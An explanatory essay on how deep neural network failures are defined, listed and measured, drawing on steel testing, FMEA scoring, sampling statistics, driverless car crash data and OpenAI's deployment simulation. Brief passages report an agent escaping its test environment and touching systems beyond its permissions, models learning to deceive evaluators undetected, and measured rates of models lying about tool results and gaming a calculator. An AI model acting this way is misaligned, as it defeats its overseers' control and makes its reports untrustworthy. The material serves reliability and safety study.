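# How the failures of deep neural networks are characterised and tested

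## What counts as a failure, and what engineers know about a material

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. People use these networks to label photographs, to write text and, increasingly, as agents, which run software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The networks fail in ways that their builders often discover only afterwards. Testers look for failures, count and classify them, investigate their causes and try to predict where the next ones will occur. Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from older branches of engineering. An engineer who has measured a few hundred steel specimens can predict how an unbuilt bridge will carry its load. It is much less clear whether tests of a neural network yield that kind of knowledge.

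### What a network computes

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Its first layer consists of many units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result, often after replacing a negative result with zero. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.8, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of zero, such a unit passes on 0.2. If the second weight is −1.5 instead, the sum is −0.2 and the unit passes on zero. The next layer does the same with these results, and the last layer gives a score for each possible label. A language model also works through layers of weights, but it scores possible next words or pieces of words. An agent is a language model running in a loop with a program that executes the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it.

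A network gets its weights through training, which typically starts from random values. Training compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each weight ends up with its value because that value, together with millions or billions of others, lowered the error on the examples. No weight has a requirement behind it, whereas in ordinary software a programmer can usually point to the line that handles a given case and to the requirement behind that line.

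The examples therefore serve as the specification, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. This assumption can fail badly. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Presumably that rule fitted the training photographs well, and there was no separate written specification to rule it out. Writing one is hard because no one knows how to define, in terms of pixels, what it means for an image to contain a car. Mathematical proof can rule out only narrow classes of error, so engineers rely on testing for large networks.

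### Failures and the conditions they depend on

A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement while the system is in use under stated conditions. A strange output that breaks no requirement is not a failure. A failure mode is a class of failures that share a recognisable pattern or cause, such as a classifier mistaking bears for dogs because the bears are standing on grass.

The stated conditions, called the operating domain, are the inputs, users and circumstances for which the builders intend the system and for which a claim about it holds. A driving system's domain might be motorways in daylight and good weather. Ideally the system would refuse to operate anywhere else, but the National Academies committee points out that the check for fog may itself rely on a learned component, which will sometimes be wrong. Even inside its domain, the system can encounter something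 new, such as a new kind of vehicle.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. It can arise because the training data include few examples from part of the domain, or because they came from a simulator that differs from the real world. It can also arise from a change in the mix of cases, which can raise the error rate because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to lower overall error. Suppose that a diagnostic network errs on 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. At a university hospital where rare cases make up 2% of the total, its error rate is about 1.4%. At a rural hospital where they make up 30%, the same network, with unchanged weights, has an error rate of 6.7%.

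### What a claim of reliability has to contain

Any error rate therefore applies only to a particular set of conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) state in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating domain (which they call an "operational envelope") and documented evidence.

Their definition of failure covers both the result and how a system reaches it. An agent fails if it finishes its task by using a password without permission, and a model fails if it gives a correct answer after invalid reasoning. A model that notices a gap in its reasoning and refers the case to a person succeeds. The rule about reasoning is demanding because it makes the failure count depend on someone's judgement of the written reasoning, which, as they acknowledge, may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Their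 rule that evidence lapses when the conditions materially change is easier to apply. For an agent, such a change can be a new model, prompt, tool or collection of documents to search.

They work through a case from self-driving cars. The domain is public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019, and a failure is a disengagement, when the car leaves autonomous mode. The evidence is 479 disengagements at four companies and the miles driven. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, and Zoox had 58. But Zoox had the higher rate, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with Waymo's 0.083. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the uneven scatter of events between months, they could not distinguish the decline from no change. Cruise's fall of 7% a month could still be distinguished from no change after the same correction.

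These figures cover only disengagements, so they leave out cases where a car does something dangerous and nobody takes over. They cannot substitute for a crash rate.

### Strength, fatigue and scatter

The basic number for steel is its yield strength, which engineers measure with a tension test. ASTM, the standards organisation, requires this test in its specification for bridge steel. A machine pulls a specimen and records the stress, which is the force divided by the cross-sectional area. At low stress, the steel springs back when the machine releases it. Above the yield strength, some of the stretch is permanent. Where the change is gradual, engineers by convention define the yield strength as the stress that leaves a permanent stretch of 0.2%.

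The most common structural steel in the United States is Grade 50, named for its nominal minimum yield strength of 50 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch). The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) cites more than 3,000 tests on Grade 50 plates from six North American mills, with an average of about 58 ksi. Engineers also know how much strength varies within a single plate, where the standard deviation is about 8%.

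Metal that bears a load once may still crack under a much smaller load that recurs often enough. This is fatigue, which Wöhler studied in the nineteenth century in railway axles that broke at stresses well below yield. To measure it, engineers load specimens repeatedly and plot the stress range S, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in each cycle, against the number of cycles N to failure. AISC's *Design for Fatigue* (2022) gives the resulting rule for bridges:

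S = (A/N)^(1/3)

The constant A depends on the shape and quality of the joint. For Category C, a common class of detail, it is 44 × 10⁸ ksi³. Such a detail should last 550,000 cycles at a stress range of 20 ksi and 4.4 million at 10 ksi, so halving the stress range makes it last eight times as long. Designers use a cautious line that lies below most of the test results. If every stress range stays below a threshold, 10 ksi for this category, the life is theoretically infinite. *Near-Threshold Fatigue Strength of a Welded Steel Bridge Detail* (2000) describes tests of up to 250 million cycles, the longest of which ran for nine months, with loads proportional to the weights of 27,000 real trucks.

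### Why 299 specimens

Because strength varies, a designer cannot safely use the average. Aircraft engineers use a design allowable, a deliberately low value with a statistical guarantee. The main American source for metals is the MMPDS handbook, and *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties* (Rubadue, 2015) gives its definitions. An A-basis value is one that at least 99% of the material should equal or exceed, with 95% confidence. If the minimum in the steel's purchasing specification is lower, the handbook uses that minimum. A B-basis value uses 90% instead of 99%. The US rule for airliners, in eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, requires the 99% level where the failure of a single member would make a component lose its structural integrity. It allows 90% where neighbouring members can take up the load.

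An engineer who assumes nothing about the distribution of strengths can use the weakest specimen's strength as the statistical value, given enough specimens. Call q the strength that exactly 99% of the material exceeds. The weakest specimen's strength is too high a value only if every specimen is stronger than q. The probability of this is 0.99 for one specimen and 0.99 to the power n for n independent specimens, which is 0.05004 for 298 specimens and 0.0495 for 299. The engineer therefore needs 299 specimens to bring the risk below 5%, which is what 95% confidence means here. For a strength that 90% of the material exceeds, 29 specimens are enough. The same reasoning also bounds the failure rate of a network, with test inputs in place of specimens.

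If one of the handbook's standard curves fits the data, 100 specimens are enough, because the curve's assumed shape is used to estimate the tail. In either case, the calculation assumes that the specimens are independent. Three hundred specimens from a single melt would share that melt's peculiarities, so the handbook requires material from ten melts and ten production lots. Rubadue adds that producers often differ significantly. For 3D-printed metals, MMPDS (2021) lists the same sample sizes, 100 or 299, but a user cannot rely on the published value alone. MMPDS's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization* (2025) also calls for evidence that the maker is producing good material. A trained network is closer to printed metal than to rolled plate in this respect, because so much depends on how one particular maker ran the process.

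Allowables account for variation in the material. For the loads, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) prescribes a safety factor of 1.5 on the limit load, which eCFR defines, in the parallel rule for helicopters, as the greatest load expected in service. A wing expected to carry at most 100 tonnes must therefore be able to hold 150. This margin covers whatever the tests and calculations missed. Engineers can apply such a factor because load is a quantity they can multiply, but there is no agreed definition of a photograph 1.5 times as hard as the hardest one expected.

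### Five tests for a material-like property

A material property is a quantity that engineers measure by a standard test on samples and use to predict how the material will behave under other loads and in other structures. A measured quantity deserves the name if it passes five tests:

1. A standard procedure gives a number.
2. Other laboratories reproduce the number within known scatter.
3. It holds for new samples of the same specification, such as next year's plate from another mill.
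4. An equation carries it to conditions that nobody has tested, and engineers know where the equation stops working. The fatigue rule does this for stress ranges and numbers of cycles.
5. Values for the parts combine into a prediction for the whole, as the strengths of beams and joints do in the calculation for a bridge.

Measuring a classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of photographs easily meets the requirement for a standard procedure, and another laboratory with the same weights and files should get nearly the same figure. Copies of a network are identical, so they show no scatter. A retrained version, however, is a new sample, and the evidence about its predecessor may not apply to it. Researchers dispute whether a theory of deep learning can provide an equation that predicts behaviour under untested conditions.

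Calculating a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts is also risky. If two agents each fail on one task in ten and one checks the other, both will fail on one task in a hundred if their failures are independent, but on one in ten if they always fail on the same tasks. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence.

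### What the ships and the Comet taught

Engineers did not understand from the start how metals fail, so it would be unfair to hold neural networks to that standard. On the night of 16 January 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* broke in two at a dock in Oregon, in still water, with the air at about −3°C. According to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding institute TWI, the ship's steel was of a quality that had proved acceptable in riveted ships. An American board of investigation later considered 4,694 welded ships from the wartime programme, many of them Liberty cargo ships, and found that 970 had suffered fractures. It blamed notches in steel that was notch-sensitive at the ships' operating temperatures, and specifications that did not exclude such steel.

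*Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan* (Williams and Meyerson, 1949) examined a ship that had broken in two at sea the previous December. Its plates met the applicable standards of strength and ductility. According to the committee that published the findings, nobody regarded notch sensitivity as an important part of steel quality when the builders bought the steel. Strength tests on any number of specimens would not have exposed the problem, because they measured resistance to a different failure mode.

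Engineers responded by measuring toughness. In the Charpy test, a hammer strikes a small notched bar, and the energy the bar absorbs indicates its toughness at that temperature. Fracture mechanics then supplied an equation, which in its simplest form is K = σ√(πa), where K is the stress intensity produced by a crack of length 2a in a plate under stress σ. The plate breaks when K reaches a critical value for the steel. At 30 ksi, a plate whose steel has a critical value of 100 (in ksi times the square root of an inch) can have a crack up to about 7 inches long before it breaks. If cold halves the critical value, that limit falls to less than 2 inches. Real designs need corrections for the shape of the plate and crack and for stresses left by welding, but engineers can apply the equation to cracks that nobody has tested.

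The Comet, the first jet airliner, failed for another reason. Its makers tested for the right failure mode, fatigue, but used an unsuitable fuselage. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* reports that de Havilland pressurised a prototype fuselage to twice its working pressure, well above the 1.33 times that the rules required. In 1953, with Comets already in service, the company fatigue-tested the same fuselage, which lasted 16,000 cycles against an intended life of 10,000. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, and in April another was lost near Naples after 900. Investigators never settled the cause at Naples because they lacked wreckage, though the explanation for Elba appeared to fit.

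The explanation was fatigue near the corner of a squarish window. The earlier overpressure had hardened the prototype's metal at such corners by cold-working, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal of any aircraft in service. The stricter strength test had therefore made the later fatigue test unreliable. From 1956, British rules required manufacturers to use a cabin for fatigue testing that had not been through a strength test.

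## Listing the possible failures before testing

The standard strength tests on ship steel worked as intended, but nobody had listed notch sensitivity as something to test. Testers of neural networks can make the same mistake, so they first list what could go wrong. The usual method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which hospitals adopted from the aerospace and car industries in the 1990s.

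### One row for a chest X-ray classifier

A team from several professions begins an FMEA by mapping the whole process. For each step, the team writes down its purpose, how it could fail, what would cause that failure, whom the failure would harm, how anyone would notice, and what would prevent or limit the harm.

Suppose that a hospital uses a network to label chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, and that a radiologist reads only the abnormal ones. One row of the analysis might look like this:

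| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Label every abnormal film as abnormal |
| Mode | The network labels a film with a broken rib or collarbone as normal |
| Cause | Very few training films showed such fractures |
| Effect | The patient goes home without treatment |
| Detection | None at the time; the patient may come back in pain, or a later audit may find the film |
| Control | Add fracture films to the training set; have a radiologist read the "normal" films too; exclude patients with suspected injuries |

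The failure mode and its cause come from a real case. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a classifier whose F1 score fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 at a hospital. The F1 score combines the share of abnormal films that the network finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Many of the films it missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, and only 0.46% of the training examples had that label.

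The shortage of examples is a likely cause of those misses, but it may not explain the whole drop. Abnormal films made up 48.4% of the training set and 27.9% of the hospital's test set. When abnormal films are rarer, a larger share of the alarms is false, so the F1 score falls even if the network is as accurate as before on both normal and abnormal films. If the development films had the same mix as the training set, and the network's precision and recall on them were equal, this effect alone would account for about half the drop, and adding more fracture films would not reduce that half.

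The team then scores each row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A detection score of 10 means staff would hardly ever notice the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and works on the rows with the highest numbers first. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024) do this for an AI step in medical imaging in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*. They assume they know nothing about the model's robustness, so they give faulty predictions from a non-robust model 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for detection, which makes 240. A hardware failure has a risk priority number of only 5, because it is rare and staff would notice it at once. In the first round, the team ignores any checks already in place. It then adds controls and scores the rows again.

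For the missed fracture, a team might choose 5 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 8 for detection, and the product is also 240. If a radiologist read the "normal" films too, the detection score might drop to 3 and the product to 90.

### Why the product misleads

The same network can also report a collapsed lung that is not there. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI findings in chest X-rays, notes that in the worst case this leads a doctor to insert a chest tube the patient does not need. Suppose the team gives this failure 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and, because a radiologist reads every film the network flags, 3 for detection. The product is 120, half that of the missed fracture.

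That ratio is meaningless because the scores only show order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 5, but the scale doesn't specify by how much. The team could just as well have labelled these two levels 20 and 5. The order of severity would be the same, but the chest tube would score 300 and move ahead of the fracture. On the occurrence scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, 1 stands for failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases and 10 for failures in more than 5%. The second kind is at least 500 times as frequent, but its score is only ten times as high.

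Multiplying the scores also hides important differences. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products. In the car industry's scheme, a hazardous fault that occurs without warning and a flaw in fit and finish can both score 360 when each affects about one vehicle in three. The flaw in fit and finish scores as high as the hazardous fault only because engineers cannot detect it at the design stage.

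One alternative is to add the scores, an option that the international standard IEC 60812 has included since 2018. This makes sense if each score is a logarithm, so that one more point always means, say, ten times as many failures, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. But *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) finds that addition makes ties more common, with up to 75 combinations sharing one total. Wheeler would rank by severity first, then by occurrence and then by detection. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, users of the car industry's newer handbook look up the three ratings together in a table, so that good occurrence and detection scores cannot cancel out a high severity. Ranking by severity first puts a grave failure that almost never happens ahead of a slightly milder one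 that happens daily. For a network, it is better to use the scores only to decide what to test first, and then to replace the occurrence score with a measured rate.

### What the published lists sort

A team can borrow entries from published taxonomies, but it has to know what each one classifies. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues classified developers' mistakes, such as a badly chosen training setting or an unrepresentative training set, which belong in the cause column. They read 1,059 items from the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow, interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, and found 375 faults of 92 types. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) still used these types as its reference list.

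Their records also show how hard it is to know when such a list is complete. They stopped reading when a round of items produced no new broad category, but that round still produced 13 new specific types, and the interviews then added 27 more. Programmers post about code that crashes but seem to post less about mistakes in training.

Language models rely on attention, a part of the network that sets how much each word influences the processing of every other word. In *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks*, Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked whether the older lists cover its faults. They searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the forums of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, for words such as "attention" and "transformer" in posts from 2021 to 2024, and found 861 items. They removed general discussion, feature requests, items that reported no fault in an attention-based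 network, duplicates and posts with too little detail, which left 555 faults from 96 projects.

Two of the researchers then labelled each fault by component, symptom and root cause, which took each of them about 555 hours. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 95% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. Jahan and colleagues reached 0.91 for component, 0.85 for symptom and 0.93 for root cause. These values are high, but the two coders had written the codebook together and revised it as they went. Their agreement shows that two people can apply the categories consistently, but another team starting from the same posts might have drawn up different categories.

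Only 27.6% of the faults fitted the existing deep learning categories, and another 20.4% were ordinary programming errors. The remaining 52% fitted no earlier taxonomy, so the researchers created seven new categories for them. The search terms favoured posts about attention, which probably raised that share. In one example, the language model BERT stored intermediate results to save time when a text grew longer, but did not update the positions of the new words, so its output was wrong and no error message appeared. The older taxonomy would put this fault under "Model", but that label is too broad to help a programmer find it. Broad categories are more likely than narrow ones to still apply when designs change, but they are less useful to a tester.

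In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An attacker may, for instance, want to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output or extract private data. A hospital could use the scheme to consider who might tamper with the X-ray films used to train its system. The scheme doesn't cover failures that happen without an attacker, such as the missed fracture.

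Pan and colleagues sort by the level at which a failure arises:

1. **Component:** the model, its data or its software goes wrong, as when a classifier mislabels a film.
2. **Operating loop:** an agent picks the wrong tool, relies on out-of-date memory, skips a check or does not stop.
3. **Conduct:** the agent does something that it has no permission to do.
4. **Network and governance:** errors spread between agents, or the people in charge fail to supervise them.

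The FMEA for AI assigns failure modes to these levels and gives causes, warning signs and controls for each. For an agent with corrupted memory, one warning sign is that it keeps repeating an unsupported statement, and one control is to filter what it may store. A single incident can involve every level. In the recent security tests where agents reached real systems, an agent found a way out of the test environment (level 1), continued past its limits (level 2), affected systems it had no right to touch (level 3) and did so under weak oversight (level 4). A tester who looked only at the model would miss most of that incident. The scheme is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for failures than for counting them by category.

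### Evident and hidden failures

The detection column matters more than its single score suggests. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, explains the difference between evident and hidden failures. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not discover that the spare is flat until it is needed. In a refinery, a rarely used valve can be stuck open unnoticed for months until a furnace malfunctions and someone has to cut off the fuel. Operators can investigate and repair an evident failure, provided that it does not destroy the plant, but they have to look for a hidden one to find it.

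In the imagined hospital, radiologists look only at the films the network flags, so they see its false alarms but not the fractures it misses. If the hospital relied on their complaints, it would conclude that the network's main fault was raising too many false alarms. To find missed fractures, it could have a radiologist read a random sample each month of the films the network labelled normal.

Of the attention-specific faults that Jahan and colleagues studied, 63.8% produced an obvious symptom such as a crash, 21.9% gave wrong results that only an inspection would reveal, and 14.2% showed up only after long operation or in rare conditions. The true share of hidden faults is probably higher, because the researchers could collect only faults that someone had noticed and written about.

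Training can also hide a failure that was evident before. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them by putting it in a simulated situation where it would gain by doing so. If they then train the model to pass such tests, they reward honesty and undetected deception equally. This is a good reason to keep some tests out of training, though MIRI presents it as an argument, without an experiment of its own.

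### Reports without a count of uses

Incident reports are a good source of failure modes. In one case that Pan and colleagues cite, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Anyone building an airline chatbot should now list misstating a policy as a possible failure. But we can't tell from this case how often chatbots do this, because nobody recorded how many questions they answered correctly.

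For the self-driving cars, disengagements could be divided by miles driven, and the company with the most disengagements did not have the highest rate. Dividing incident reports by the number of uses gives only the rate of reports, not the rate of errors. If a chatbot draws 20 reports in 2 million answers, its report rate is 1 in 100,000, but if customers report only one error in fifty, its true error rate is 1 in 2,000. If customers are more likely to report errors by one chatbot than by another, comparing the two report rates does not reliably show which chatbot makes errors more often.

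For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest counting hours of work or tool calls. They know of no public dataset that records agents' failures in the field alongside such counts, and they consider this a bigger obstacle than the lack of another taxonomy. Until such a dataset exists, they use incident reports to identify causes but not to calculate failure rates.

### Failures nobody has imagined

A team that lists failures in advance can include only those its members think of. Two hospital teams had each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the use of two antibiotics. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the results with 22 incidents that staff at the same hospitals had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure involved in 13 of these. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common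 type of incident in the database. The teams' probability scores also had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. The sample is small and staff do not report everything, but an FMEA that overlooks the most common reported failure is not enough on its own.

One remedy is to combine the two sources. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, identified 36 failure modes for a lung radiotherapy service and checked them against two years of local incidents. This check requires a record of past incidents, which a newly trained model doesn't have, and its predecessor's record may not apply to it.

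Aviation has the longest experience with this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe its procedure in eight steps. Engineers describe the environment and what the system must do in it, look for circumstances that could lead to harm, write safety requirements and check that these cover every hazard. Only then do they specify and build the system, verify it against the requirements and argue the whole case for its safety. If a remedy creates a new hazard, as a fire suppression system does if it can itself fail, they return to the earlier steps. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, all accidents of modern aircraft have come from requirements that did not cover the hazards, and none from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the makers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

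Their main answer is to assure the whole system instead of the component. The US aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft. Engineers can also add a simple, well-tested guard that keeps the system operating within safe limits. For example, a nuclear plant's protection system measures a few pressures, temperatures and flows. It does not need a model of everything that might happen in the core, so it can also stop accidents whose causes nobody listed.

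A guard is practical only where checking a result is easier than producing it. Checking whether a chest X-ray is normal means reading it, so the only reliable guard in the imagined hospital is a radiologist who reads every film, and the hospital loses much of the time it hoped to save. An agent's actions are easier to check. Pan and colleagues recommend an independent gate that checks each action against the agent's permissions and that the agent cannot switch off. If the gate allows connections only to approved addresses, it should block an attempt to reach any other computer, whatever led the agent to try. Someone still has to decide which actions to forbid, but that list is much shorter than a list of everything that could lead an agent to take them.

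## Measuring how often a network fails in ordinary use

In a failure mode and effects analysis, the occurrence score is a guess. A tester can replace it with a measured rate by drawing cases at random from the operating domain, running the network on them and counting the failures. If the failure is rare, this requires a very large number of cases and an accurate grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure). A grader that wrongly flags even a small share of acceptable outputs can report many more failures than there are.

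### What a clean run proves

Suppose that a network fails on a share p of all cases. As with the 299 specimens of an aircraft metal, the probability that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A network that handles 1,000 cases without a failure has a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on its failure rate. Showing with the same confidence that it fails at most once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 cases without a failure.

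The 95% isn't the probability that this particular network is below the bound. That probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. A test of the 1-in-100,000 claim that tolerates one failure therefore needs about 474,000 cases. The tester has to choose the number of cases in advance, because extending a test only after the network has failed it gives the network a second chance to pass. If the developers retrain the network to remove the failure, the count of test cases strictly speaking starts again from zero.

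### Related cases and repeated runs

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but test sets often contain groups of similar items, such as ten wordings of the same question. If the results within each group of m items have a correlation of ρ, the n items are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 questions made from 1,000 originals and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1,800. The bound after a clean run then rises from 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 600. In practice, a clean run contains no failures from which to estimate the correlation, so a cautious tester would count only the 1,000 originals.

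Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so testers often run the same prompt many times. The repeats give little information about prompts the testers haven't tried. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts and runs each 100 times has a 37% chance of drawing no bad prompt, in which case none of the 100,000 runs fails. Applying the rule of three to those runs would give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate, but the true rate is about 33 times as high.

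Repeated runs can measure consistency, and Pan and colleagues suggest reporting how often every run of a task succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs might have the same 90% chance on each run of every task, in which case it would succeed in all of eight runs on only 43% of tasks. Or it might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth, in which case the figure would be 90%. Someone who relies on the agent for the same task every day would want to know which is true.

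Failures in the field cluster too. Pan and colleagues found that the variance between months in Waymo's disengagement record was about twice what independent events would produce, which makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

### When most of the alarms are false

Few teams can afford to have people read 300,000 outputs, so testers often use another language model to grade them. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the grader catches every real failure but also flags 1 in 1,000 good outputs. It grades about 99.9% of outputs correctly, but in a million outputs it flags 100 real failures and about 1,000 good outputs. About ten of every eleven flags are therefore false, and the measured failure rate is about eleven times the true rate.

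If the tester knows how often the grader errs, a formula can correct the result:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (share of real failures caught − false alarm rate)

Here the flagged share is 0.0011. With a false alarm rate of exactly 0.001, the formula gives the right answer, 0.0001. But if the false alarm rate is known only to within 10%, the answer could be anything from zero to 0.0002. Measuring the false alarm rate even that precisely would take about 400 false alarms, and so about 400,000 outputs that people had confirmed as good.

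Having people check only the 1,100 flagged outputs takes much less work. This removes the false alarms but doesn't reveal the failures that the grader missed. If the grader missed half of the failures, there would be 50 among the roughly 999,000 unflagged outputs, and a person who read 1,000 of these at random would probably find none. Testers can instead plant known failures and see how many the grader catches, though this works only if the planted failures are about as hard to spot as natural ones.

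### Driverless cars, mile by mile

Testing driverless cars poses the same problem, with miles in place of test cases. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

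That is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)². At the rate for human drivers, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale.

Their calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's message to a system safety mailing list in December 2025, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to developers' existing confidence. Suppose that engineers think a car has a 90% chance of being five times as safe as human drivers and a 10% chance of being half as safe. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule reduces the 10% to about 1.5%. If they had started at 50%,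 it would still be about 12%. The driving helps in both cases, but the conclusion depends heavily on the initial estimate, which someone has to justify with other evidence.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It counts crashes that cause death or serious injury together, and their rate is easier to measure because they are more frequent than fatal crashes alone. The rate was 0.01 per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. These figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The exact 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

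For crashes with any injury, Waymo's rate was 0.67 and the human rate was 3.77. The human rate includes an allowance for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that allowance, it would be about 2.6, still much higher than Waymo's.

The definition of a crash can matter more than such corrections. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used reports from a period when companies had to declare almost any physical contact. The three researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the incident. Only 22% of the 736 incidents met that standard, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such incidents in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Counting all 372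 of Waymo's driverless incidents would have raised its rate to about 7.4, nearly twice the human rate.

None of those crashes was fatal, but this is weak evidence because human drivers in the same areas would have been involved in only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles. By the rule of three, zero fatal crashes is consistent with a true rate of up to about three over that distance. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human one in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to new cities or other companies.

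### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a language model on far more cases than a car company can drive miles, but the test cases have to resemble what users will ask. Many safety tests use prompts chosen because they are likely to make the model fail, so the failure rate on them doesn't give the rate in ordinary use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way to forecast how often a new model will fail after release. They take conversations between users and the current model, pick a user's message at random from these, and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. A language model checks these replies for known kinds of failure, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations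 with the new model, and the researchers compare the rate of failures it finds with the forecast.

One study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All the conversations came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The study's 20 categories of failure included forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and misconduct, such as lying about the results of a tool.

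The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they saw the results. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

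The first comparison is with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made from real prompts that had caused failures before. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the test had found no failures in any model and so could not predict a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

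The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. The median error, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), was a factor of 1.5. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Failure | Forecast | Realised | Rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
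| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

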